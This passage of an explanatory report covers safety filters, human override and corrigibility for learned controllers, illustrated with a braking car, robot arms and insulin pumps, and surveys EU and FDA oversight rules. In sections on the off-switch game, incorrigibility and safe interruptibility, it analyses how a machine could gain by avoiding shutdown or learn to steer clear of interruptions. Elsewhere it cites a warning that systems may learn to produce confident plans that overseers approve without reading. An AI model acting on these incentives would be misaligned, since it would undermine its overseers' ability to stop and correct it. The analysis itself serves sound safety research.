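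Saligrama's limit concerns unknown dynamics, not unknown preferences. If engineers know the brakes, the road and the required clearance, the controller can learn the passenger's preferences by trial and error without leaving the safe set. Preferences can still affect how quickly the controller learns about the car. If a passenger always chooses gentle braking, the controller gets no measurements of full braking, so it may have to keep assuming a maximum deceleration of 3 m/s² on a road that allows 5 m/s².

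## Who should have the last word, the person or the machine?

A driver's commands can conflict with a safety filter, just as a learned controller's can. If the driver of the braking car presses the accelerator at a gap of 13 m and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter has to block that command within a tenth of a second, too soon to consult the driver. The driver may also notice something the sensors miss, such as a child about to run into the road, and then needs a way to stop the car whatever its controller is doing. Designers have to settle both cases in advance. Experiments with drivers and operators show what happens when machines overrule people, but much of the work on the reverse is theoretical.

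### When the machine overrules the driver

Lidard and colleagues tested their filters on 83 people, who drove a simulated BMW around the Silverstone racing circuit with a real steering wheel and pedals. A slower car on the track tempted them to overtake. The failure set contained every state in which the BMW had left the track or touched the other car.

Each participant drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes under one of three conditions, then another five minutes without help. In the middle session, 29 people had a last-resort filter, which takes over completely at the edge of the safe set. Another 29 had a smooth filter, which makes the smallest correction that satisfies a barrier condition, and 25 had no help. The researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance, so that the expectation of help would affect all three groups alike.

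Both filters used the same learned safety value and differed only in how they intervened. The smooth filter acted during 30.3% of the driving time and the last-resort filter during 19.7%, but the smooth filter changed the drivers' commands less. On a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1, the average change was 0.184 with the smooth filter and 0.305 with the last-resort filter.

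| Measure | Smooth correction compared with no help | Smooth correction compared with last-moment takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sense of control | No significant difference | Stronger |
| Smoothness of the drive | No significant difference | Smoother |
| Overall satisfaction | Higher | Higher |

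Drivers with the last-resort filter also felt less in control than they had in their first session. The smooth filter intervened for almost a third of the session, yet its drivers reported about as much control as those with no filter. People therefore seem to mind large corrections more than frequent ones.

That comparison could easily have missed a loss of control smaller than 0.8 standard deviations, since groups of 29 and 25 people give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The participants sat in a stationary rig, so they judged smoothness without feeling the car move. The smooth filter had almost no failures, but its safety value came from a neural network, so this is a measured result and not a hard guarantee.

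The collision result partly reflects Oh and colleagues' decision not to train the filter to withstand an opponent that tries to crash. Such an opponent can always cause a collision by swerving sideways, so a filter that guarded against it would have made overtaking impossible.

Designers also have to choose how gradually the filter corrects. In further tests with a computer driver, a stricter limit on how fast the safety value could fall made the drive smoother but changed the driver's commands more. The researchers picked a middle setting after trying the filter themselves, and later tests supported their choice, though other drivers might have chosen a different balance.

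The final session gave a hint of over-reliance. The unassisted group's average lap times kept improving, while both groups that had used a filter became slower without it and ended up slightly behind the unassisted group. None of these differences was statistically significant, but ten minutes is a short time to lose a habit, and people use driver assistance for years.

A filter can also be wrong. A faulty sensor may report an obstacle that does not exist, or the filter may keep the car on the road when leaving it is the only way to avoid hitting a child. Whether drivers should be able to cancel an intervention depends partly on how often such mistakes occur. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 interventions are necessary and 10 are mistakes, and that drivers judge each one correctly 90% of the time. They would cancel 9 of the mistaken interventions, along with 99 of the necessary ones. If half the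 interventions were mistakes, they would cancel 450 mistaken ones and 50 necessary ones. The case for letting the filter overrule the driver is therefore strong inside its operating domain and much weaker outside it. The seriousness of each error also matters, since a needless stop on an empty road is usually far less serious than a collision.

### When person and machine steer together

In shared autonomy, an operator and a program steer at the same time, and the machine often follows a weighted average of their commands. The average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the operator steers a robot arm to the left of a post and the program steers it to the right, equal weights send the arm into the post. Guler and colleagues therefore placed their barrier filter, BarrierIK, after the averaging step, so that it checks the combined command. The program's weight also falls as the two commands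 diverge, which gives the operator more influence when they disagree about the task.

Ten people used virtual reality to steer a simulated arm that had to move three cubes through clutter into a basket. Each person tried six versions of the system, three with assistance and three without. In each set, one version ignored obstacles, one penalized the arm for approaching them, and one used the barrier filter. Assistance without the filter tended to increase collisions. Adding the filter reduced them, but people had the fewest collisions when they steered with the filter and no assistance.

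The participants were divided between those who preferred to steer with neither assistance nor obstacle avoidance and those who preferred assistance with the filter. Their ratings of workload, control and safety did not differ significantly between any two versions, which is unsurprising with only ten people. The division still matters for design because some operators would choose to have no protection. A collision in virtual reality could at most cause a failed trial, so the participants might choose differently with a real arm next to a colleague.

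The filter did not prevent every collision. It works in separate time steps and solves its constraints only approximately. In automatic tests on a path that deliberately clipped the edges of a shelf, the arm averaged 16.8 collisions with the filter and 19.3 with the penalty. Among moving obstacles, it averaged 2.05 with the filter and 1.55 with the penalty. The filter shortened the time the arm spent violating its constraints but made the joint movements jerkier.

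A safety system can push on the operator's hand and still leave the final decision with the person. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, a program calculates the command a barrier filter would have allowed and pushes on the control stylus in proportion to the difference from the operator's command, which the drone still follows. If the operator asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s² towards a wall and the filter would have allowed 0.5 m/s², the stylus pushes back in proportion to the 1.5 m/s² difference. An operator who keeps pushing can fly the drone into the wall, because the barrier condition is proven to keep the drone safe only if it follows the filtered command.

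To personalise the force, the operator watches a replay of an earlier flight and marks a few moments when the force should have been stronger or weaker. A statistical method estimates the desired force between those moments. The program then adjusts two numbers for each kind of obstacle, one for the response to distance and one for the response to approach speed. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* reports that this reduced the mean squared difference between the desired and actual force by 23% on one recorded flight in simulation.

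On a real drone, an operator asked for a stronger force near one obstacle, a weaker one near another and none near a third, and the forces on the next flight matched the request. An operator who turns off the force near an obstacle has no other protection there. A full user study is still to come, so nobody knows yet whether personalised forces prevent crashes or whether people turn off the warnings they most need.

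### Four ways to overrule a machine

A person can overrule a controller by stopping it, taking manual control, correcting it or vetoing an action.

| Act | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends the machine's task | A passenger presses a button and the car brakes to a standstill |
| Take manual control | Chooses every action from then on | The driver takes the wheel and pedals |
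| Correct | Changes an action and lets the controller continue | The driver brakes briefly, and the car then resumes its approach |
| Veto | Refuses a proposed action before it starts | A nurse rejects a dose that an insulin pump proposes |

The time available determines which of these can work. A veto suits a dose that can wait for a minute, but it cannot help with emergency braking. A person also needs warning before taking manual control. If a driver needs one second to react, the car travels 10 m before the driver brakes and another 10 m while braking. Because it must stop 2 m short, it has to hand over control at a gap of at least 22 m. At 13 m, a handover would be safe only if the filter kept checking the driver's commands.

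Stopping a machine by cutting its power can cause the harm the stop should prevent. If the braking car's brakes need power, the car would roll on and hit the obstacle 1.3 seconds later at nearly 10 m/s. A drone would fall, and a robot arm without brakes in its joints would drop under the weight of its load. Switching off an insulin pump prevents an overdose, but a patient who depends on it can become dangerously ill within hours.

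Engineers of industrial machinery have long distinguished between ways of stopping a machine. The international standard IEC 60204-1 describes three kinds of stop. The first removes power immediately. The second uses power to bring the machine to rest and then removes it. The third leaves the power on, which a robot may need to keep holding a heavy part.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, make the same point about robots that carry out a series of tasks. Cancelling a command in software does not undo a physical change, so the robot has to act to restore safety. In their simulations, attempts to return to an earlier safe state succeeded only 53.3% of the time. Some tasks could not be reversed, and other attempts failed.

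A stop button therefore needs a manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, just as a predictive filter does. For the braking car, that manoeuvre is full braking, which works only while the car is inside its safe set. If the passenger presses the button at a gap of 11.5 m, the car breaks its limit even though the button works. The filter keeps the car inside its safe set, so it also keeps the stop button useful. With a lorry close behind, the manoeuvre would have to be gentler than full braking, so engineers have to verify it for each operating domain.

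### Would a machine gain by avoiding the switch?

A controller that plans ahead might learn to avoid being stopped, since a stopped machine earns no further reward. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) study this incentive in a machine that is unsure how much its plan is worth to a person. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the machine off.

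Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Carrying it out is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the good plan and stops the bad one.

In general, if U is the plan's unknown value, deferring to a perfect judge is worth the expected value of max(U, 0). This is never less than the value of acting without asking or of switching off, and it is greater than both whenever the plan might be either good or bad. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the person's decision contains information that the machine lacks. If the machine is already certain of its plan, it gains nothing by asking.

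The argument weakens if people make mistakes. Let e be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e. The table compares this case with one where the machine gives its plan a 95% chance of being good.

| Person's error rate | Value of deferring, 60% chance of a good plan | Value of deferring, 95% chance of a good plan |
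|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 8.45 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| Best option without asking | 0 (switch off) | 8.5 (carry out the plan) |

When the machine is 60% confident in its plan, deferring to the person remains the best option until the person is wrong about 43% of the time. If its confidence rises to 95%, a human error rate of 10% is enough to make carrying out the plan slightly better than deferring. This is reasonable if the machine's confidence is justified, since a fallible person would then stop many good plans to catch a rare bad one.

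The machine may instead be confident because its designers gave it the wrong initial probabilities, known as a mis-specified prior. If the true chance of a good plan is 60%, the machine will carry out a plan worth −2 when deferring to the same fallible person would have been worth 4.6. The machine skips the person's check because of an error that the check could have caught.

Carey (2018) develops this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, with examples in which programming errors remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine learns a person's goals from what the person does. Carey argues for shutdown mechanisms that rely on weaker assumptions, such as that one small verified module works correctly. A stop circuit that bypasses the learned controller has this advantage because it works regardless of what the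 controller has calculated.

### What a controller learns from being stopped

A controller that people can bypass with a button can still learn to avoid the situations in which they press it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) illustrate this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside. Its designers reward the outside work more. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. The robot may therefore learn to stay inside, although nobody wanted to change its task.

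Suppose a completed trip outside is worth 10, an interrupted trip is worth 0 and sorting is worth 6. Two standard learning algorithms respond differently. Each updates its estimate of an action's value from the reward r and the value of what comes next:

Sarsa: r + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Q-learning: r + γ × value of the best available next action

γ is the discount factor, set to 1 in this example. Sarsa includes the interruptions in its average, so it values going outside at (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and learns to stay inside. Q-learning uses the best available continuation, which is worth 10, so it keeps going outside.

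Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the machine's policy. They call a learning algorithm safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it converges on the behaviour that would be best without them. They prove that Q-learning has this property under suitable conditions, and that Sarsa has it after a small modification.

The property is useful, but it concerns only what the machine learns in the long run and doesn't ensure that any particular stop ends safely. The machine must also keep exploring the states in which people interrupt it, so the theory lets interruptions take effect with a probability that rises towards 1 slowly enough to allow exploration. An emergency stop that sometimes did nothing would be unacceptable in a car, so engineers would have to let the machine explore those states in simulation or behind a safety filter.

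Ignoring interruptions can also waste information. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* how robots can learn from them. A robot that copies recorded demonstrations may drift into a situation that none of them covers, and its errors then build up. People often take over at this point, so their actions show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes.

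Whether a controller should learn from a takeover depends on why it happened. If a passenger brakes because the approach feels too fast, the controller should update its estimate of what the passenger wants. If a mechanic stops the car to inspect a tyre, the controller should learn nothing about driving from the stop. Recording the reason for each takeover would help engineers tell these cases apart. They can also store the person's actions as examples to copy without penalizing the controller for being stopped, since a penalty might teach it to avoid people who are likely to intervene.

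A controller should treat corrections by a safety filter differently from corrections by a person. In the separation theorem, the filter is part of the system, so the controller learns to work around it. This is desirable because a perfect filter intervenes only when an action is unsafe. But people intervene for many reasons, and a controller that learned to work around them would be harder to oversee.

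### How well do people oversee machines?

The off-switch game shows how much depends on the person's error rate, but a recent test of an approval system did not measure it. Qin and colleagues built a software layer that sits between a robot's planner and its motors and holds risky requests until a person approves them. In simulated spaces that the robot shared with people, the layer blocked 100% of unapproved requests. Without the approval step, all of them went ahead. But no person took part in the test, and a program drew the approvals at random, so the results give no evidence that people would approve the right requests.

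A person also needs to know when to intervene. While the robot was working, the same system detected only 61.3% of the violations that the researchers introduced. It detected just 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close, mainly because it responded to proximity only when someone had selected the settings for shared spaces. An operator who relied on its alerts would have missed most of these cases.

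Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on overseers' attention. They write mainly about software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as programming, but much of the underlying research concerns automation in general. People show automation bias, a tendency to accept automated suggestions even when these are wrong. Someone who has to approve one request after another may stop reading them, which the review calls approval fatigue. When a machine rarely needs help, its overseer loses track of the situation and has trouble stepping in.

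The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over in the rare cases the machine cannot handle. The slower laps after assistance in the racing study are weak evidence of this pattern.

Poor oversight can also spoil the data a machine learns from. If a tired overseer approves a bad action and the developers count the approval as a success, training will make similar actions more common. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a system could learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans because these win approval. A controller that learns from human takeovers has a similar weakness, since a person who does not intervene may be satisfied or may not be watching.

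Their remedies include asking overseers to record their own decision before seeing the machine's, giving them breaks, and having them regularly do the task unaided. Organisations can also measure attention by planting known errors and counting how many the overseer catches. If an overseer catches 16 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Catching 160 of 200 would narrow it to about 74–85%. For a car or robot arm, the planted errors would have to appear in simulations or recordings, where a miss cannot hurt anyone.

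These are mostly proposals drawn from earlier research, and Mitchell and colleagues do not test them together. They acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that measuring overseers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. Better attention would help mainly with slower decisions, such as noticing that a car now brakes later than it did last month.

### What European law requires

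The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's online edition of the rule, *Article 14*, gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

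The people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

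The interruption has to let the system "come to a halt in a safe state", so a switch that only cuts the power would not be enough for a machine that is dangerous without power. For remote biometric identification, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

Article 14 gives people the power to override a system's outputs, but it does not require that they be able to override every safety filter. The stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and letting a driver accelerate into an obstacle would hardly serve that aim. The article also sets no standard for how well overseers must perform. A company could give its staff a working stop button and training on automation bias without measuring how many errors they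 catch.

These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements running late. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in section A of the Act's Annex I.

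Machines such as cars and insulin pumps fall under product law. As adopted in 2024, the Act listed medical devices in section A and road vehicles in section B. For section B products, the sector's own legislation largely replaces the Act's requirements. Article 14 therefore applies more directly to an insulin pump than to the braking car.

The amending EU regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, one of the routes by which AI in a product becomes high-risk. A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that serves solely for convenience or to optimise performance does not qualify. A learned filter that prevents overdoses would therefore be a safety component, but a separate program that only learns when a patient prefers reminders would not.

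## Which designs keep preferences and safety limits apart, and who may change each?

The European definition of a safety component is easy to apply when an insulin pump runs its overdose filter and reminder program as separate software, but harder when a single network has learned both tasks. This separation also determines what a user can change without weakening a safety guarantee. Engineers can separate preferences from safety limits in four ways: with a filter outside the learner, constraints inside the optimiser, a menu of settings certified in advance, or objectives in strict order of priority.

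### Filters, constraints and menus

A filter outside the learner separates preferences from safety limits most cleanly. The manufacturer can replace the entire learned controller and keep the safety proof, although the new controller may drive badly until it has trained with the filter.

When the safety limits are constraints inside the optimiser, the controller searches for the action that best suits the user among those that respect the limits, as in the adaptive cruise control of Ames and colleagues. A controller that also plans ahead can slow down early instead of running into its limit. The weakness is that one calculation handles both preferences and safety limits. If engineers add a comfort term that slows the calculation, it may miss its deadline, leaving the car with no safe action ready, so they have to retest the limits even after a change meant to affect only comfort.

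A menu restricts the user to settings that engineers have certified one by one. SafeAdapt's box of permitted network parameters is a continuous version of a menu. Menus suit machines too complicated for anyone to compute a safe set, since engineers can certify a setting by trial. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five settings with four options each make 1,024 combinations.

Switching between two certified settings can also be unsafe. Suppose a passenger selects the fast approach 40 m from an obstacle, then switches to the gentle one at 13 m, while the car is still coasting at 10 m/s. If the car then brakes at the gentle setting's 1.3 m/s², it will hit the obstacle at 8.1 m/s. Engineers have to certify switching between settings as well as the settings themselves, or put a safety filter beneath the menu of settings.

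### Objectives in order of rank

With lexicographic objectives, a lower-ranked objective counts only among options that tie on every higher one, just as a dictionary compares the second letters of two words only if their first letters match. If safety ranks above speed, no weight on speed, however large, can make the controller choose a less safe option.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents learning algorithms for such rankings. One kind learns a separate value for each action under each objective. In each state, it keeps the actions whose value for the top objective is within a tolerance τ of the best, then filters the remaining actions in the same way for each lower objective in turn. Skalse and colleagues prove that this method converges on a policy that is optimal under the ranking. The proof assumes finitely many states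 and actions, enough exploration, and a tolerance smaller than any genuine difference between the values of two actions.

How much the user can still choose depends on the wording of the top objective. Suppose the car is 40 m from the obstacle and its top objective is to stop as far away as possible. Only full braking achieves that, so the car always stops 30 m away and the passenger's preferences have no effect. If the top objective is instead to stay out of the failure set, every action that keeps the car in its safe set satisfies it equally well, and the passenger has as much freedom as with a perfect filter.

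Learned values rarely tie exactly. Suppose the top objective is to minimise the discounted probability of breaking the clearance. The network estimates this at 0.0012 for coasting and 0.0010 for gentle braking, with errors of up to 0.0005. Under a strict ranking, the controller chooses gentle braking, although the difference may be noise, and a passenger's wish to hurry has no influence on the choice. With a tolerance of 0.001, the two actions would count as tied.

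But that tolerance applies to every decision, so the losses can add up to τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.001, a car that could have kept the probability at zero may end up with 10%. To limit the total to 0.1%, τ would have to be 0.00001, which is fifty times smaller than the estimation error. The tolerance has to be larger than the estimation error but small enough that the total loss is acceptable, and there may be no such value.

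*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five goals for AI agents in general, to make them corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and shutdown. In order, the agent should defer to people, keep its off switch accessible, tell the truth, limit its side effects and do its task. The design keeps the goals as separate functions and adds them up with weights so far apart that a lower goal should not outweigh a higher one. Nayebi proves that the agent defers in a version of the off-switch game with incomplete information. For longer tasks, the proof bounds the probability of violating any safety goal, even if the agent has learned each function with some error and plans imperfectly, but it does not rule out violations.

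When weights are widely spaced, the outcome of a near-tie depends on precision. If the task is worth between 0 and 1, and a safety difference of 0.01 must always outweigh it, the weight on safety must exceed 100. With a weight just above 100, a safety difference of 0.001 contributes only about 0.1, so the task can outweigh it. If each of five levels outweighs the next by a factor of 100, the top weight is 100 million times the bottom one. An error of one part in 100 million in the top function then changes the total as much as the task's full range does.

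| Design | What the proof covers | What the user can alter | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter outside the learner | Every action keeps the machine in its safe set, whatever the controller proposes | Any preference, at any time | The filter has the wrong model, safety value or limit |
| Constraints inside the optimiser | Every plan respects the limits, if the model is right and a plan exists; with a cost budget, only the average | The weights in the objective | No plan exists, or a change to the objective disturbs the shared calculation |
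| Certified menu | Each listed setting, and each switch that engineers have checked | The choice from the list | The user reaches an unchecked combination or switch |
| Ranked objectives | The optimal policy gives up nothing on a higher objective to gain on a lower one | The lower objectives | Estimation errors break ties, or the tolerance adds up |

For a hard limit such as the car's clearance, the filter is the best of the four designs because its guarantee holds even if the learner has not converged. Ranking seems more useful above the filter, for ordering the goals used to choose among safe actions.

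Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether a tampered-with agent will ever violate its safety goals, although it is possible to check a limited number of steps. A guarantee therefore depends partly on who can modify the agent.

### Who may change what

The asymmetry between tightening and relaxing a limit suggests a division of authority.

| Change | Who may make it | Condition | Example in the car |
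|---|---|---|---|
| New preference | The user | None, as long as the filter stays the same | A gentler approach |
| Tighter limit | The user for a personal margin, the safety engineer for the baseline | The machine can meet the new limit from its present state | Clearance raised from 2 m to 2.5 m |
| Looser limit | An authorised person other than the user | Evidence that it is safe, and a tested way back | Clearance lowered from 2 m to 1.5 m |

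Users should be free to change their preferences because they know best what is comfortable, and the filter already protects everyone else. An approval step would slow the machine's adaptation and add to the requests that tired overseers approve without reading. This rule works only if engineers classify settings by their effects, so a "sport" mode that alters the brakes belongs with the limits.

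Tightening a limit can require little scrutiny beyond the feasibility check, because a needlessly strict clearance usually just delays the passenger, while one that is too loose can lead to a pedestrian being injured. Sometimes a stricter limit is also dangerous, for example if it makes a delivery robot so cautious that it blocks a fire exit.

Someone other than the user should decide whether to relax a limit, because a passenger who asks the car to pass an obstacle at 1.5 m is not the one standing beside it. The manufacturer's engineers also have an interest in looser limits, which may reduce complaints about slow driving. This is a reason for outside review where the possible harm is serious.

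A run of good rides is not enough evidence for loosening the filter. If the car makes n independent approaches without a violation, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that the true violation rate is below about 3/n. Showing that violations occur in fewer than one in 10,000 approaches therefore takes about 30,000 clean approaches. Engineers can collect some of this evidence without exposing anyone to the looser filter's risks by recording what it would have allowed while the old one stays in control.

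Restoring the old limit after relaxing it tightens the constraint, so this change must also pass the feasibility check. The engineer can restore the limit immediately for cars that can still meet it, and from the next obstacle onward for the others.

These rules depend on the original limit being right. Suppose traffic stops just beyond a level crossing, and the car can clear the tracks only by stopping 1.5 m behind the vehicle in front. A fixed clearance of 2 m would leave it on the tracks. At 1 m/s the car needs only 0.1 m to stop, so engineers could certify a shorter clearance for walking pace, but someone has to anticipate the case. A strict approval process makes such mistakes slower to correct.

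Limits that protect only the user can also be criticized as paternalistic. Some people with diabetes have built their own automated insulin systems from open-source software instead of waiting for approved ones. They know their own bodies and bear most of the risk. The criticism is weak for the car's clearance, which protects someone else, but stronger for a limit on insulin, though less so when the wearer is a small child. One compromise is to limit what the machine may do on its own but let adults switch it off and decide for themselves. People who object to a limit also need a way to challenge it, and whoever set it should have to review it at fixed intervals.

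### Signed, staged and reversible updates

A rule about authority needs software that enforces it. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes an architecture in which a learned "proposer" suggests actions and a separate "safety oracle" scores them. An enforcement layer then allows or blocks each action under an explicit policy. It stops the action and queues the case for review if the oracle is too unsure of its score or if auditors have examined cases of that type too little.

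People or programs search for failures the oracle missed, check them against written norms and prepare corrections, which they release in batches. Each batch has a digital signature, a version number and the results of tests for unintended side effects. It may also change thresholds. The operator rolls out each batch to the fleet in stages, watches for problems and can withdraw it. A permanent log links each decision to the version that made it. Humans can intervene in the norms, the thresholds, the rules for escalating cases and the approval of releases.

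The main benefit is that a newly discovered danger can often be handled with a small change to the oracle, without retraining the controller. Malomgré and Simoens demonstrated the software on a learned spatial oracle and on a stand-in for a hospital's text assistant, but acknowledge that they do not yet have empirical evidence for all the intended uses.

Some parts of the design would need to change for physical machines. The example policy blocks the action or halts the system when uncertainty is too high. A text assistant can safely answer "I don't know", but a moving car needs a manoeuvre that ends in a safe state. Withdrawing a batch across a fleet is also riskier than reinstalling old software on a server. If the batch relaxed a limit, each car has to check that it can meet the old limit before switching back.

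Proposals to extend autonomy step by step apply the same caution to the controller. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes validated deployment, runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight among its ten principles for AI agents. For effects on mental health, it recommends gradual real-world trials, as in medicine. Bengio and colleagues note that the evidence behind the ten principles varies considerably. Insulin pumps, which went through clinical trials, have a longer record of being given autonomy gradually.

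### Automated insulin delivery

Insulin lowers blood glucose. Too much can make a person lose consciousness within hours, while too little leads to high glucose and eventually ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. An automated system has a glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm that chooses the doses. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether such a system may be sold.

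The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* on the first algorithm for the Omnipod 5 pump shows how the pump's maker, Insulet, extended its autonomy. Thirty-six people used the system for two weeks, spending about three days at each of three cautious glucose targets. Sixteen of them spent the first two days in a supervised hotel or rented house, and the other 20 started at home only after all 16 had completed that stage. Then 240 people used the system at home in a 13-week trial. The FDA's conditions still excluded children under six, pregnant women and people who needed less than 6 units of insulin a day.

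Insulet's newer algorithm, for the Omnipod 6, calculates a dose every five minutes from predicted glucose over the next hour. The FDA's clearance documents (2026) show who controls each part.

| Part of the system | Who or what sets it | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose target | The wearer | 100–150 mg/dL |
| Activity mode, for exercise | The wearer | A target of 150 mg/dL for up to 24 hours |
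| Manual mode, with the algorithm off | The wearer, with guidance from a clinician | A personal programme of background insulin, plus requested doses |
| Adaptive insulin rate | The algorithm | Follows past insulin use and the wearer's habits in requesting doses |
| Range of targets, and response to lost data | The manufacturer, subject to FDA review | Fixed for the wearer |

This is a certified menu with a learned component inside it. The wearer's target is a preference that affects safety. In the early 36-person study, children at a target of 110 mg/dL averaged 27% of the time above 180 mg/dL, compared with 46% at a target of 150. However, the median share of time below 70 mg/dL, which is too low, was 0.9% at the lower target and 0.5% at the higher one. The groups were small, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why "tighter" is ambiguous here, because a change that protects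 the wearer from low glucose exposes them to more high glucose. The menu therefore has a limit at each end.

The fixed limits apply to settings and doses, and none guarantees a glucose level. In the 13-week trial, the median child spent 1.48% of the time below 70 mg/dL, or about 21 minutes a day. Food, exercise and illness affect the body too unpredictably for a hard guarantee, so the evidence for the pump's safety comes from trials.

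If the sensor fails, the algorithm can't measure the state it is controlling. After 20 minutes without readings, the Omnipod 6 enters a limited mode. It delivers insulin no faster than the wearer's programmed background rate or a rate based on past use, whichever is lower. If those rates are 0.8 and 0.6 units an hour, for example, the limit is 0.6. Automated dosing resumes when a valid reading arrives. This fallback is better than continuing to adjust doses without readings or stopping all insulin, because it rules out large automatic doses while still supplying some of the insulin the body needs.

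### How the pump's limits changed

Insulet has also relaxed a limit. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm that lowered the minimum target from 110 to 100 mg/dL. The company's evidence was a simulated trial, which found that predicted results at 100 were non-inferior to real results at 110, meaning they were not worse by more than a preset margin. Innolitics, which runs a database of device clearances, reports that data from 32,332 users helped to validate the simulated patients and that the review took 176 days. An authorised body therefore approved the change based on evidence, and a wearer who does badly at 100 can easily select 110 again.

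For the Omnipod 6, Insulet changed what the algorithm learns from. In a trial called STRIVE, 132 participants used the new and old systems for four weeks each, in random order. The new system was non-inferior on time below 70 mg/dL, time below 54 mg/dL, time in the normal range and average glucose. Everyone then used it for another four to six weeks at a glucose target of 100 mg/dL while trying to request no more than three insulin doses a day. They requested nearly 50% fewer doses, and the algorithm delivered more insulin to compensate. Time at low glucose was still non-inferior to that with the old system. The main danger of an algorithm that adapts to its user's habits is that it might overshoot as the user does less, and this phase tested for that.

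No participant had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis, but the trial was too short to provide much evidence about rare events. If everyone completed it, they used the new system for 20 to 25 person-years in total. The earlier trial recorded three episodes of severe low glucose in 60 person-years, none of which the FDA review attributes to the device. At that rate, 20 person-years of use would include one episode on average, with a 37% chance of none.

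The US rule for this type of device, the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), addresses rare events and the link to the sensor. Manufacturers must keep collecting data after sale where the agency considers it necessary. They must also show that treatment remains safe when communication fails and that the controller can handle data outside the specified bounds. The device must store its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, and must have a way of updating its software that preserves safety and performance. By default, it may take glucose readings only from sensors that meet the FDA's standard for this use.

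Insulet submitted its changes to the FDA under the 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA used this procedure to review new performance specifications for connected sensors and Insulet's request to include adults with type 2 diabetes. Smaller changes may not need a submission, but the manufacturer must still review, approve and document them. The daily adjustment of each wearer's insulin rate is part of the cleared design, so it needs no further approval.

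A manufacturer can also ask for approval of future changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out this option for medical software that uses AI. The manufacturer submits a plan for the FDA to review, and can then make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Some modifications still require a new submission. The FDA record for the Omnipod 6 algorithm shows no authorised plan, so Insulet cannot use this route for it yet.

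Such plans partly address the objection that approval is slow, because the regulator examines a whole class of changes once. They work best for changes that the manufacturer can describe and test beforehand, such as retraining on more data of the same kind. An unexpected danger would still require a new decision.

### The EU's rules for machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It will cover an industrial robot arm but not the braking car, because it excludes road vehicles.

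The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" among six categories that a third party, not the manufacturer, must assess. A machine with such a system built in also needs third-party assessment, but only of that system.

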